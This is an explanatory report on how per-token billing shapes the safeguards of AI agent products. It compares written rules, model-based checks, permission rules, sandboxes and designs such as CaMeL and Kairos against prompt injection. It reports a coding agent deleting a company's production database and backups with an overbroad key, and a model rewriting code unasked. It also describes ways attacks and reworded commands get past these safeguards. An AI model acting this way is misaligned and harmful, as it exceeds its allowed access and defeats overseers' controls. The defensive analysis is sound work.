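# How usage-based pricing shapes the safety architecture of AI agent products

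## How agent products are billed and how their safeguards are built

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send messages over many steps, often with no human input after the first request. Companies sell agents for programming, customer service and office work. Many of these companies use usage-based pricing, which Stripe's *AI companies and usage-based billing* defines as charging in proportion to what a customer consumes. The usual unit for language models is the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates roughly four characters per token and about 2,500 tokens for an average web page.

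Sellers build safeguards against the mistakes agents make. Some safeguards increase the number of tokens by adding to the text a model reads, while others are ordinary code and add almost no tokens.

### One database, three safeguards

Suppose a company uses a coding agent and wants to be sure that it never deletes the production database, which customers depend on. The worry is realistic. The internal log of agent misbehaviour at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, includes attempts to alter a production database. In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database. Its founder said that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database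 in nine seconds* reported. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage.

The easiest safeguard to try is a written rule. Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and the company can add a line to it forbidding any change to production. Anthropic warns that the model treats such files as "context, not enforced configuration". The line influences what the agent attempts, but so does everything else the agent reads, which can include hostile instructions that someone has hidden in a web page, file or email (prompt injection).

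The company can also have a second model review each command before it runs, as Claude Code does in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this second model as a classifier, a model that only sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and says it looks for destructive steps such as mass file deletion. This kind of safeguard, a model-based check, can stop a deletion that nobody thought to forbid in writing, but it can also misjudge one. The written rule and the model-based check are both context-based safeguards, meaning that they give a model text to read and work only if that model draws the right conclusion from it.

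The company can also withhold the database credential, the password or key that opens a connection. The database server then rejects every connection the agent attempts, whatever the model generates. This is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary code enforces it and always gives the same result for the same input. PocketOS had no such control between its agent and the production database. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch in staging, the test copy of the system, and then used an access key with broad permissions. A key limited to staging would not have given the agent access to the production database.

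Agent products commonly include two more deterministic controls. A permission rule is a stored rule that allows, blocks or requires human approval for a given kind of action. Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. For typed commands, however, the rules match text, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses the same operation written as "git -C . push". Anthropic tells customers not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion through curl, a general program for web requests, so a rule that blocked the usual database commands would not have matched it.

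A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Course slides from UT Austin describe it as a boundary that the operating system enforces even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing. It covers routes that rules on individual tools leave open. Claude Code, for instance, can reach a file through its own reading tool or through any program it starts from the command line, and the University of Vermont cautions staff and students that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. A sandbox would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if it had blocked the cloud provider's address. But a company whose agent needs that provider for other work would have to open the address, and would again have to consider what the agent's key allows.

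The safeguards also differ in how many tokens they add. The written rule is sent to the model again with every request, and the model-based check makes requests of its own. A missing credential uses no tokens until the agent attempts an action that requires it, and then only the few needed to read an error message. Blocking a whole tool in Claude Code shortens the model's input, since the program removes that tool from it.

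### Why the bill grows with every step

A language model retains nothing between one request and the next, so the program around it has to send the whole session again each time. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* traces this through a very small job, the repair of one failing test:

1. The first request carries the seller's standing instructions, the definitions of the tools, the customer's CLAUDE.md file and the customer's message. The model answers by asking for the test file.
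2. Claude Code appends that file and sends everything again. The model asks for the file under test.
3. Claude Code appends the second file and sends everything again. The model makes an edit.
4. The result of the edit goes out with everything before it. The model runs the test.
5. The test output goes out with everything before it. The model writes a short summary and stops.

Longer jobs make the repetition expensive. If a session opens with 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each step, the model reads 10,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* requests. For 50 requests that is about 1.7 million tokens, although the final request is only 59,000 tokens long. For 100 requests it is about 6 million, so doubling the steps more than triples the tokens read. InfoQ (2026), summarising OpenAI's description of its coding agent Codex, also describes the growth in data sent as quadratic. A 200-token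 safety rule at the top of the session adds 200*n* tokens, or 20,000 over 100 requests.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use by running eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and most of the difference was input text. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Higher spending did not reliably improve accuracy, which levelled off, and the more expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. A customer who saw only the total would struggle to tell whether a safeguard, a hard problem or an unproductive loop had raised it.

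Providers charge different prices for input, output and cached tokens. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include its reasoning and tool calls. Output costs more because the model produces it one token at a time. Cached tokens are input tokens that the server has already processed and can reuse through prompt caching. In late 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the input price, depending on how long the server keeps it.

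Caching covers a request only from its start up to the first change. Standing instructions sit near the front and rarely change, so they are cheap to repeat after the first request. Changing them mid-session is expensive because the server must reprocess everything after the change.

When Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads were the largest item in every phase of the work because there were so many of them. That model's cached reads cost a tenth of the input price. The ratio is now a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2. Accumulated history, including any safety instructions in it, therefore makes up a smaller share of a current bill than it did in their measurements.

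### Who pays for an extra token

Under a flat-rate plan, the customer pays a fixed fee per period, usually with a usage limit, and the seller pays for each extra token up to that limit. Extra tokens still affect the customer because they count toward the limit. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suited chat products because typical users consumed a predictable, bounded amount, and that this assumption does not hold for agents.

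Under per-token billing, the customer pays the seller's price for every extra token. Billing in credits often works the same way. On the Amazon and Microsoft cloud marketplaces, for example, Anthropic calculates a customer's token charges in dollars and converts them into units worth one cent each. Customers can therefore tell little from the word "credit" on an invoice unless they know what uses the credits up.

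Salesforce, the business software company, uses credits differently. In May 2025 it introduced a price of 20 credits, or $0.10, for each action taken by its Agentforce agents, such as updating a customer record (Salesforce, 2025). Its earlier price was $2 per conversation. An action covers up to 10,000 tokens, and a larger one uses more credits, so Salesforce bears the cost of extra tokens only below that threshold. Under Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026), customers on certain editions also pay 2 to 16 credits for each prompt, depending on its class. An extra model call can therefore add to these customers' bills, though a slightly longer call generally would not.

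Outcome-based pricing shifts the most cost to the seller. Fin, a customer service agent from the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 when it resolves a customer's request. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Fin charges at most once per conversation and nothing for a failed attempt. Fin's maker therefore pays for every token, including those used in conversations that earn nothing. A request counts as resolved if the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more help, even if the customer is dissatisfied.

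A single product can fall under two of these arrangements. Claude Code draws on a seat allowance when a company buys it through a Teams or Enterprise plan, but Anthropic bills per token when the company uses it through the developer console. The same model-based check could therefore cost Anthropic money under the seat plan and bring in revenue under per-token billing. This makes it harder to infer a seller's motives from its product, because both kinds of customer run the same program.

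### Companies that sell models and companies that resell them

A seller's profit on an extra token depends on whether it runs the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own models, so they earn the token's price minus the cost of computing it. A company that builds its agent on somebody else's model, as Cursor did in the PocketOS case, has to buy the token first and profits only if it charges the customer more than it paid.

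Some resellers earn nothing from extra tokens on certain models. The sales software company Clay, for example, passes on the token cost of the more expensive reasoning models without a markup, according to the venture capital firm a16z. The firm advises companies that build applications on models to charge mainly for recognisable pieces of work or for results, and to charge separately for tokens where model use is unusually expensive or volatile. Of the 50 technical buyers it surveyed, 27 preferred credits tied to such work and 14 preferred tokens. Its advice reflects an investor's concern with profit margins, but it also matters for safeguards, because a seller with a fixed price per task keeps whatever it saves by shortening or caching prompts and pays any extra cost a safeguard adds.

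A seller has an incentive to sell more tokens only if it charges per token and earns a margin on each one. The incentive is strongest where the seller also runs the model, but owning the model does not create it alone. Fin, for example, runs on models that its maker trained, and Salesforce completed its purchase of that company in September 2026 (Salesforce, 2026). As long as Fin charges per resolution, a longer prompt costs its owner money.

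Does billing by the token lead sellers to prefer safeguards that consume tokens over deterministic controls that consume almost none? If so, would that preference be visible in their products, especially in the default settings?

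## What the two kinds of safeguard cost and what they stop

How much a seller could gain from safeguards that consume tokens depends on how much they add to the customer's bill and whether a deterministic control could do the same job. If no deterministic control could, the customer would need the context-based safeguard however the seller charged for it.

### One session at late-2026 prices

Consider a session like the one in the previous section, which opens with 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each step, 300 of them written by the model. Over 100 calls, the model reads 5.95 million tokens, of which 109,000 are new and the rest come from the cache. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the session costs about $2.30: $0.55 to process and store the new text, $1.17 to reread the cached text, and $0.60 for the output.

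Real sessions cost roughly this much. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) recorded an average cost of $1.30 for about 54 steps when Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on real software problems. The assumptions above give $1.05 for 54 calls at that model's prices.

The 20,000 tokens that a 200-token rule adds over 100 calls would cost 8 cents without caching and cost half a cent with it.

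A model-based check costs far more. If a second model reads 10,000 tokens before each of 40 actions, it reads 400,000 tokens, which cost $1.60 at the full input price. If nine tenths of the text repeats from one check to the next, caching cuts the cost to about $0.32. A seller can also run the check on a cheaper model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens, the same checks would cost $0.40 without caching.

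A blocking rule adds no tokens while the agent stays within it. When the program blocks an action, the agent has to try something else, which adds one call to the session. That call adds about 110,000 tokens, nearly all of them cached, and costs about 3 cents.

| Safeguard in a $2.30 session | Extra tokens | Extra cost | Increase in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule of 200 tokens, cached | 20,000 | $0.005 | 0.2% |
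| Model-based check of 40 actions, nine tenths cached | 400,000 | $0.32 | 14% |
| Model-based check of 40 actions, uncached | 400,000 | $1.60 | 69% |
| Blocking rule, never triggered | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| Blocking rule, triggered once | 110,000 | $0.03 | 1.4% |

Steeper caching discounts widen the cost gap between a check that rereads old text and one that reads new text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists input at $8 per million tokens and cached reads at $0.20. The same session would cost about $3.50 on that model, and the uncached check would add $3.20.

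A customer would still find most of these amounts hard to spot, because the cost of the same task can double from one run to the next. Cost also depends on the model. In tests by Bai and colleagues, which all used the open-source agent program OpenHands, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on the same problems. When asked to estimate their own token use before starting, the models consistently guessed too low, and their estimates correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best). A customer would therefore notice a check that added 14% only in an itemised bill or an average over many runs.

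Bai and colleagues traced one session call by call. Rereading the history added a steady baseline cost, and costs peaked when the agent opened a new file or received test output. In the worked example, cached text accounts for half the bill, although a cached token costs a hundredth as much as an output token.

### What written rules do to an agent's behaviour

The half-cent figure covers only the text of the rule. An instruction can also change how much work the agent does, which can affect the cost much more.

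Gloaguen and colleagues tested context files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, its counterpart for many other agents. They ran four agent-model combinations on 300 problems from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written a context file. Each combination worked with no file and with a model-generated file. On the smaller projects, it also worked with the developers' file.

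Model-generated files raised costs by 20% on the well-known projects and 23% on the smaller ones, and had no significant effect on the share of problems solved. The developers' files raised costs by up to 19%. They also raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference small enough to be chance.

Very little of the extra cost came from the text of the context files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developers' files raised the average bill from $1.15 to $1.30. The average file had 641 words (roughly 850 tokens), and including it in 45 cached calls would cost about 1.5 cents. The other 13 or 14 cents came from extra work. Agents with a context file ran more tests and searched and read more files, and the two OpenAI models also produced more reasoning tokens. A safety instruction such as "run every test before each commit" would presumably raise the bill in the same way, while "never change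 the production database" would add little beyond the cost of its own text.

Instructions can also reduce the work an agent does. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks each and found no measurable effect of context files on correctness, though the experiment was so small that it could have missed even a large effect. One project's context file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner.

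Both studies suggest that agents usually follow the instructions in a context file. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used a particular package manager 1.6 times per problem when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. But an instruction to use a convenient tool is easy to follow, while a safety rule has to hold in the rare case where the task, the user or a hostile document pushes the agent to break it.

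Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a case closer to that. In their simulated airline, the agent receives the company's policy as a document and has to apply all of it while handling customers, some of whom make false claims. The booking system carries out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. GPT-4o mini completed 29.6% of its runs correctly, and succeeded on all five attempts for only 8% of the tasks. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message to alert an operator. GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of its runs correctly but still attempted changes that the policy forbade. The models on sale in late 2026 are newer and probably have lower error rates.

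Written protections are weaker still against prompt injection. AgentDojo, the standard test, plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads during simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, found that these attacks succeeded 47% of the time against an unprotected agent running GPT-4.1. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text lowered the rate to 44.6%, and the rate was 49.2% when that text was marked as data. Repeating the request worked better with Qwen3.6-35B, lowering the rate from 28.3% to 14.4%.

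Adding a second model can stop more attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, had a model rewrite everything the agent's tools returned and remove anything that looked like an instruction. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 58% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. They conclude that the attacks in the standard tests are too weak if such a simple defence can stop them all. The second model can also be misled by the hostile text it reads, and stopping every known attack does not show that it will stop new ones.

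### Code that checks each action

Reddy and colleagues then added four short pieces of code to the airline, none of which called a model. Each one checked a proposed change against the current state of the database and either allowed it or returned a reason for refusing it. One refused a cancellation unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken made the booking eligible.

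The code checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, on a single set of runs. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts because the code read only the booking. Agents without the checks handled it correctly at most once.

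Checks written in code can also be wrong, and a faulty check repeats its error every time it applies. In the audit, the cancellation check blocked 161 actions, all correctly, but a check on baggage allowances blocked 42 actions, 40 of them legitimate. Removing the baggage check raised the success rate. Some agents also kept retrying a blocked action until the task failed, using tokens on every attempt.

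Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have produced part of the gain. More forceful wording could hardly have helped with the deceptive customer, because the agent knew the rule but was mistaken about the facts.

### CaMeL and the designs that followed

The airline checks work because somebody could list the forbidden changes in advance. Prompt injection is harder to block this way, since a hostile instruction may ask for something that is perfectly normal in another context, such as sending an email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, handles this by tracking where each piece of information came from. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain the design, which works roughly as follows:

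1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted material directly.
2. When the program needs something from such material, a second model reads it and returns a value, such as a date or an address. This model cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter, the ordinary code that runs the program, labels every value with its source and carries the labels along as values are combined.
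4. Before a sensitive action, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy and refuses the action if, for instance, private data would go to a recipient that the policy does not allow.

A hostile email can therefore supply a false value but cannot change the plan. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack, but it requires the interpreter to track every flow of information. Garby and colleagues found gaps in that tracking. A secret could leak through a branch of the program that did not run, because the interpreter never labelled the value that the branch would have changed. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that secret or untrusted data cannot influence results that should be independent of it. The proof does not cover exceptions that the program marks explicitly or what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

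This security reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. When Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the agent completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83% with no defence. Garby and colleagues similarly found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing code. Better planning should recover tasks that fail because of a faulty program, but not those that the policy forbids.

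CaMeL also uses many tokens, even though ordinary code makes its security decisions. According to Hempel and colleagues, its developers reported that it used about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of a normal agent. At those ratios, the $2.30 coding session would cost about $6.40, and the increase would be more than twice that from the uncached model-based check. The overhead is larger with some models. In the tests reported in *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL used about 127,000 input tokens per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, roughly ten times as many as a rival defence whose usage was close to an unprotected agent's. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the overhead to repeated model calls for writing code, and reports that CaMeL took 13 times as long to run as an unprotected agent.

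A deterministic design can therefore bring in more token revenue than a context-based one. Wanting to sell tokens would give a seller no reason to avoid CaMeL, so CaMeL's absence from a product would be poor evidence of a pricing motive.

Newer designs use code to decide clear cases and call a model only for the rest. ToolFence approves tool calls that match a plan made in advance and sends the others to a separate model for review, which keeps the running time to 1.6 times that of an unprotected agent. Kairos, built by Hempel and colleagues, also delays doubtful actions. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and every file change and network request must pass through a monitor outside it. The monitor blocks any action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that determine what it does, such as a recipient or web address, come from a trusted source and the destination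 is allowed to receive the data. It holds all other actions while the agent keeps working with a temporary copy. Before a held action takes effect, a separate model compares it with the user's request and with what the agent has done since.

In ordinary AgentDojo runs, the code let through 83% of actions without calling a model. Calling the model for the rest increased token use by 17.7%, or by 33.6% when the agent was under attack. The attack success rate fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence (85.1%, compared with 82.7%).

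Hempel and colleagues also switched the model off and had the code refuse every doubtful action. Attack success did not measurably change, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. On this test, the code provided nearly all of the security, and the model let legitimate work through.

### Costs that no token bill shows

Blocked work costs money even though nobody bills for it. If every attempt cost as much as the $2.30 session, the strict version of Kairos would cost about $5.40 per completed task, even though it is the cheapest safeguard per attempt. The version with the model would cost about $3.20, including the model's extra tokens, and an unprotected agent would cost about $2.80.

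An engineer also has to write and maintain the code. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends four hours writing and testing one rule in code, the same $400 would pay for the uncached model-based check in 250 sessions, the mostly cached one in about 1,250, or the 200-token written rule in 80,000. A company with a few agents and a rule that seldom matters may reasonably choose the written version.

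Checks continue to cost money after the first version is built. Reddy and colleagues conclude that each check needs an audit for every policy and every model, since a set tuned on one model can block too much with another. One of their checks for a simulated shop mistakenly rejected requests the agent had already corrected. They also had to decide what to do if a check crashed, and chose to let the action through, which keeps the agent working but removes the protection.

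Running the controls takes little time or money by comparison. Kairos added about two milliseconds to each file operation, and Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour to run a hosted agent session, on top of the tokens. Other costs are larger. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists sandboxes, automated tests, security scans, reviewers' time and rework among the costs that companies spread over several budgets, while the model bill is a single visible figure. Managers will overestimate the savings from deterministic controls if they look only at the model bill, and underestimate them if they look only at the engineering budget.

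### Where one can replace the other

The two kinds of safeguard are substitutes when code can decide the question from facts it can read. For example, code can check whether a booking is refundable, whether a command would reach the production database, or whether a file lies outside the project. In these cases, the deterministic control is more reliable and uses fewer tokens. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on a prompt in such cases "Pretty Please" and advises companies to enforce a rule in code whenever it is defined precisely enough.

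Even then, the written rule can be worth keeping beside the code. In the session above, the rule costs half a cent and a blocked attempt costs about 3 cents, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents one blocked attempt in every six sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about instructions in general, that a short, specific command can lower the total cost by preventing failed exploration, even though the agent rereads it on every call.

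Code cannot replace a model or a person when the answer depends on what somebody meant. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out the old test accounts. Code can confirm that the agent is working on the test database and stop it after 50 deletions, but it cannot determine which accounts the user considers old, or whether to keep one that a colleague opened yesterday. Reddy and colleagues exclude rules that depend on intent from their method, along with any that call for legal interpretation or human judgement.

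Some attacks get past both kinds of safeguard. Garby and colleagues found that only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against their system, and both exploited the same task, in which the user tells the agent to make a payment according to instructions in a file. An attacker who controls the file can therefore control the payment, and checking provenance doesn't help because the user asked the agent to trust that source. When the attacker could adapt, 8.8% of attacks got past Kairos. These were also aimed at tasks that delegate authority to a document, and the reviewing model mistook the document's instructions for the user's. Blocking every payment based on a file would stop these attacks, but it would also block legitimate payments.

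For most work, then, the safeguards complement each other, and the order in which they act matters. In Kairos, the model can release an action that the code has set aside as doubtful, but not one that the code has refused. An attacker who deceives the model can therefore get it to release only the doubtful actions. A product with only the model-based check lacks this limit and sends every action it reviews to a model. A combined design uses extra tokens only on the actions the code leaves undecided, so a seller that charges for the model's reviews would earn less each time it improved the code's rules.

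## The argument that per-token billing favours context-based safeguards, and the replies

A seller that charges by the token earns money each time an agent reads an instruction, retries a failed step or has a second model check an action, but almost nothing when a permission rule blocks the action. Critics of per-token billing infer that sellers will focus on instructions and model-based checks and neglect sandboxes and permission rules, even if nobody intends it.

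An article published by the technology publisher O'Reilly criticises companies for paying for AI customer support agents to work through 10,000 tokens of reasoning before approving a $15 return, a decision that older rule-based software made for a fraction of a cent. That much reasoning costs 20 cents at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. According to the article, the rest of the money goes on blind retries and "verifier agents debating one another".

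Engineers at Microsoft describe an "additive reflex" among people who build agents. When a run gives a weak result, builders usually add more context, reasoning, retries or sub-agents. This habit fits the argument, but many of these builders pay for the tokens they add. They probably add text because it is quick to write, and sellers may do so for the same reason.

The software company Quesma placed 14 models in the same small code project and sent each one the message "Hi". GPT-5.5 used two tool calls on average and Claude Sonnet 5 used 24. In one run, Sonnet read every file, rewrote part of the program and saved the change, though nobody had asked it to. Quesma points out that a model that explores more brings in more revenue for its vendor, but doubts that anyone pads the work deliberately, since competition and flat-rate plans discourage it. Claude Fable 5 used only about three calls,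 and Anthropic sells both Claude models by the token, so its billing cannot explain the difference between them.

### Services whose buyers cannot judge what they needed

Hourly billing has a similar flaw. Ben Levine's *An Old Problem in New Clothes* compares sellers of agents with consultants who bill by the hour and gain from prolonging a project, and with mechanics who recommend unnecessary repairs. Customers have long known about the flaw and mostly put up with it. According to MPT Solutions' *Stop Paying by the Syllable*, law firms still bill mainly by the hour after thirty years of experiments with other fees because the alternatives require both sides to define a successful result in advance.

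Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot easily verify its quality or how much of it was needed, even afterwards. Car repair is the standard example. A mechanic can exploit the customer's ignorance by replacing a part that still worked (overtreatment), leaving a faulty part in place (undertreatment), or billing for a part that was never fitted (overcharging). In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) class language models as credence goods and warn against relying on sellers' concern for their reputation to keep them honest. They cite the car industry, which falsified emissions data despite close regulation.

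The worry about safeguards is overtreatment, in which the seller provides more than the customer needs. An agent's customer is better informed than a driver at a repair shop in one respect, because the seller counts every token, while most human effort is much harder to measure. But the customer cannot tell from the count how many tokens the job required. Safeguards are especially hard to judge because they guard against rare events. A company that has gone a year without losing a database cannot tell whether the model-based check prevented a loss or whether none would have happened anyway.

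### A model of the seller's gain

Suppose a seller can do the same job with either a model-based check or a deterministic control. The check uses *s* extra tokens per session, which the seller sells at price *p* per token and serves at cost *c* per token. Choosing the check adds (*p* − *c*)*s* to the seller's profit per session under per-token billing, but reduces it by *cs* under a flat-rate plan.

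Other effects of the choice can outweigh this direct gain:

- The check may fail more often than the control would. Let *L* be the extra loss per session that customers can expect as a result, and *a* the share of it that falls on the seller through refunds, legal claims and damage to its reputation.
- The higher bill may drive customers to cheaper rivals. Let *q* be the share of sessions the seller loses in this way, and *M* what it earns on a session, including the check.
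- Customers may use the agent more if a control gives them the confidence to leave it running unattended. Let *u* be the extra tokens per session they would have bought with the control in place.

The seller's whole gain from choosing the check under per-token billing is then

(*p* − *c*)*s* − *aL* − *qM* − (*p* − *c*)*u*.

In the $2.30 session described earlier, a mostly cached check of 40 actions added $0.32. If serving tokens costs the seller half of what it charges for them, the check earns the seller 16 cents per session under per-token billing and costs it 16 cents under a flat rate. The table adds the other terms one at a time, with values chosen to make the seller worse off.

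| Term added | Assumption | Effect per session | Seller's net gain | Gain disappears if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Serving costs half the price | – | +$0.16 | – |
| Incident losses | Seller bears 5% of a $5 expected loss | −$0.25 | −$0.09 | Its share exceeds 3.2% |
| Lost custom | 15% of sessions go to rivals | −$0.20 | −$0.04 | More than 12% go |
| Total usage | A control would have raised usage by 20% | −$0.23 | −$0.07 | The rise exceeds 14% |

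The $5 expected loss comes from assuming that the check misses one incident that the control would have stopped in every 10,000 sessions, and that each of these incidents costs the customer $50,000. It is more than twice the session's bill. The seller still gains from the check if it bears less than $1,600 of each incident, and a contract that limits its liability to a few months' fees could easily keep its share below that. This term depends more on the contract, and less on the technology, than the other two.

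A flat-rate plan reverses the incentive that per-token billing creates. Customers who run the agent for longer use more tokens without paying more, at least until they reach the plan's limit, so the seller has a reason to avoid any safeguard that encourages long runs.

### Whether competition removes the incentive

Customers do respond to price. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, that Anthropic had announced cuts of its own, and that customers were moving to cheaper and simpler models. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Ben Evans thinks current trends point towards models becoming low-margin commodity infrastructure. If so, *p* − *c* will shrink, and so will the gain from selling an unnecessary check.

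But customers can compare listed prices much more easily than the number of tokens a job will use. A seller that lists a price 20% below its rival's and uses 25% more tokens collects the same amount for the same work. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues make this point about sellers who misreport tokens, and conclude that competition can strengthen the temptation to misreport, because the lower listed price attracts customers. The same arithmetic applies when the model really did process the extra tokens.

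*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the competition reply. It models sellers who decide how much computation to spend on each answer and customers who choose the best combination of quality and price. In its opening example, each seller charges 25% more than its costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. One seller can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. After paying, the customer is $1.09 better off with the cheaper answer and $0.55 better off with the more expensive one. The rival's best offer would leave the customer only $0.38 better off, so the customer stays with the first seller either way. The seller therefore provides the more expensive answer, which raises its profit from 6 cents to 25 cents but leaves the seller and customer together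 35 cents worse off.

The general result is that the leading seller adds computation until its offer is only slightly better than the best offer its rivals could make. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues then simulated markets using real models' accuracy on school mathematics problems. With nine ordinary models, sellers ended up generating 16 candidate answers per question, compared with 2 under an auction designed to be efficient, and the market lost 16% of the value it could have produced. With three reasoning models, it lost 0.6%.

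Competition therefore limits overtreatment to the size of the leading seller's advantage. The limit is probably looser for safeguards than for mathematics, because customers in the model know how accurate each seller is, whereas few buyers of agents know how many incidents a check prevents.

### Capacity, longer runs and resellers

A seller with no spare computing capacity cannot run a check without turning away other work. The real cost of a token is then what another customer would have paid for it, so *p* − *c*, and with it the direct gain, falls to roughly zero. This reply had some force in 2026. Ben Evans described a supply crunch in July, and DSHR's Blog (2026) quoted a report that Microsoft intended to pause new sign-ups for some tiers of its coding product GitHub Copilot and tighten usage limits as running costs rose. The reply will lose force as new data centres open, and it never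 applied fully to a company with both flat-rate and per-token customers, which can lower the limits on its flat-rate plans and use the freed capacity for checks that it bills by the token.

The reply that sandboxes allow longer runs does not depend on scarcity. The seller earns nothing while an agent waits for approval, and a customer who trusts a sandbox can let the agent continue. In the example session, going from 50 calls to 100 raises the bill from about $0.93 to $2.30, an increase more than four times what the mostly cached check adds. A seller interested only in revenue could therefore have good reason to build an excellent sandbox.

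A model-based check can also replace requests for approval, however, and may allow longer runs than a sandbox that blocks the network addresses a job needs. The argument depends on the difference in usage between the two safeguards, which could favour either, depending on the work. The sandbox probably allows the longer run for a job that stays within one project folder, but the check may do so when a job involves email and several outside services.

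Some defenders of per-token billing reply that safety tokens are too small a part of the bill to influence anyone. This is convincing for written rules, since a cached 200-token rule adds 0.2%. A seller that wanted to sell more tokens would sell far more by letting its models explore, as Sonnet did when Quesma greeted it. Model-based checks, however, added between 14% and 69% in the same session, which is enough to matter to a finance department.

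Resellers profit from extra tokens only if they add a margin. The code editor Zed charges the model maker's list price plus 10%, which it says covers infrastructure, support and higher rate limits. On the $0.32 check, Zed would collect about 3 cents before those costs. The coding agent Amp charged the model makers' own prices for tokens until it added subscriptions, according to its post *Subscriptions, At Last*. If Amp paid those prices itself, it made no money on an extra check. The incentive is therefore weak for many companies that design agent products, even when their customers pay for every token.

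### The opposite worry: too few checks

MPT Solutions argues that token billing leads to less checking because the customer's engineers see each test, trial run or verification step as a separate cost. As a result, "the team that takes supervision seriously pays the highest bill". Under a fixed price, the engineers would not see these separate costs and would run the checks without asking whether they could afford them. Although MPT Solutions offers no measurements, the mechanism is plausible, because a manager can see what a check costs this month but not which incident it will prevent.

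Pressure to save grew quickly during 2026. In April, *The Pulse* (Orosz, 2026) described developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies deliberately using up tokens to meet internal targets for AI use. Uber had spent its annual token budget in three months. By July, Fortune (2026) was reporting a UBS estimate that token costs had become a real concern for about 60% of organisations. Tom's Hardware lists Uber, Microsoft, Amazon and Walmart among the companies that have curbed their spending. None of these reports shows that a company removed a safety check to save money, but optional model-based checks would be among the easiest things to cut.

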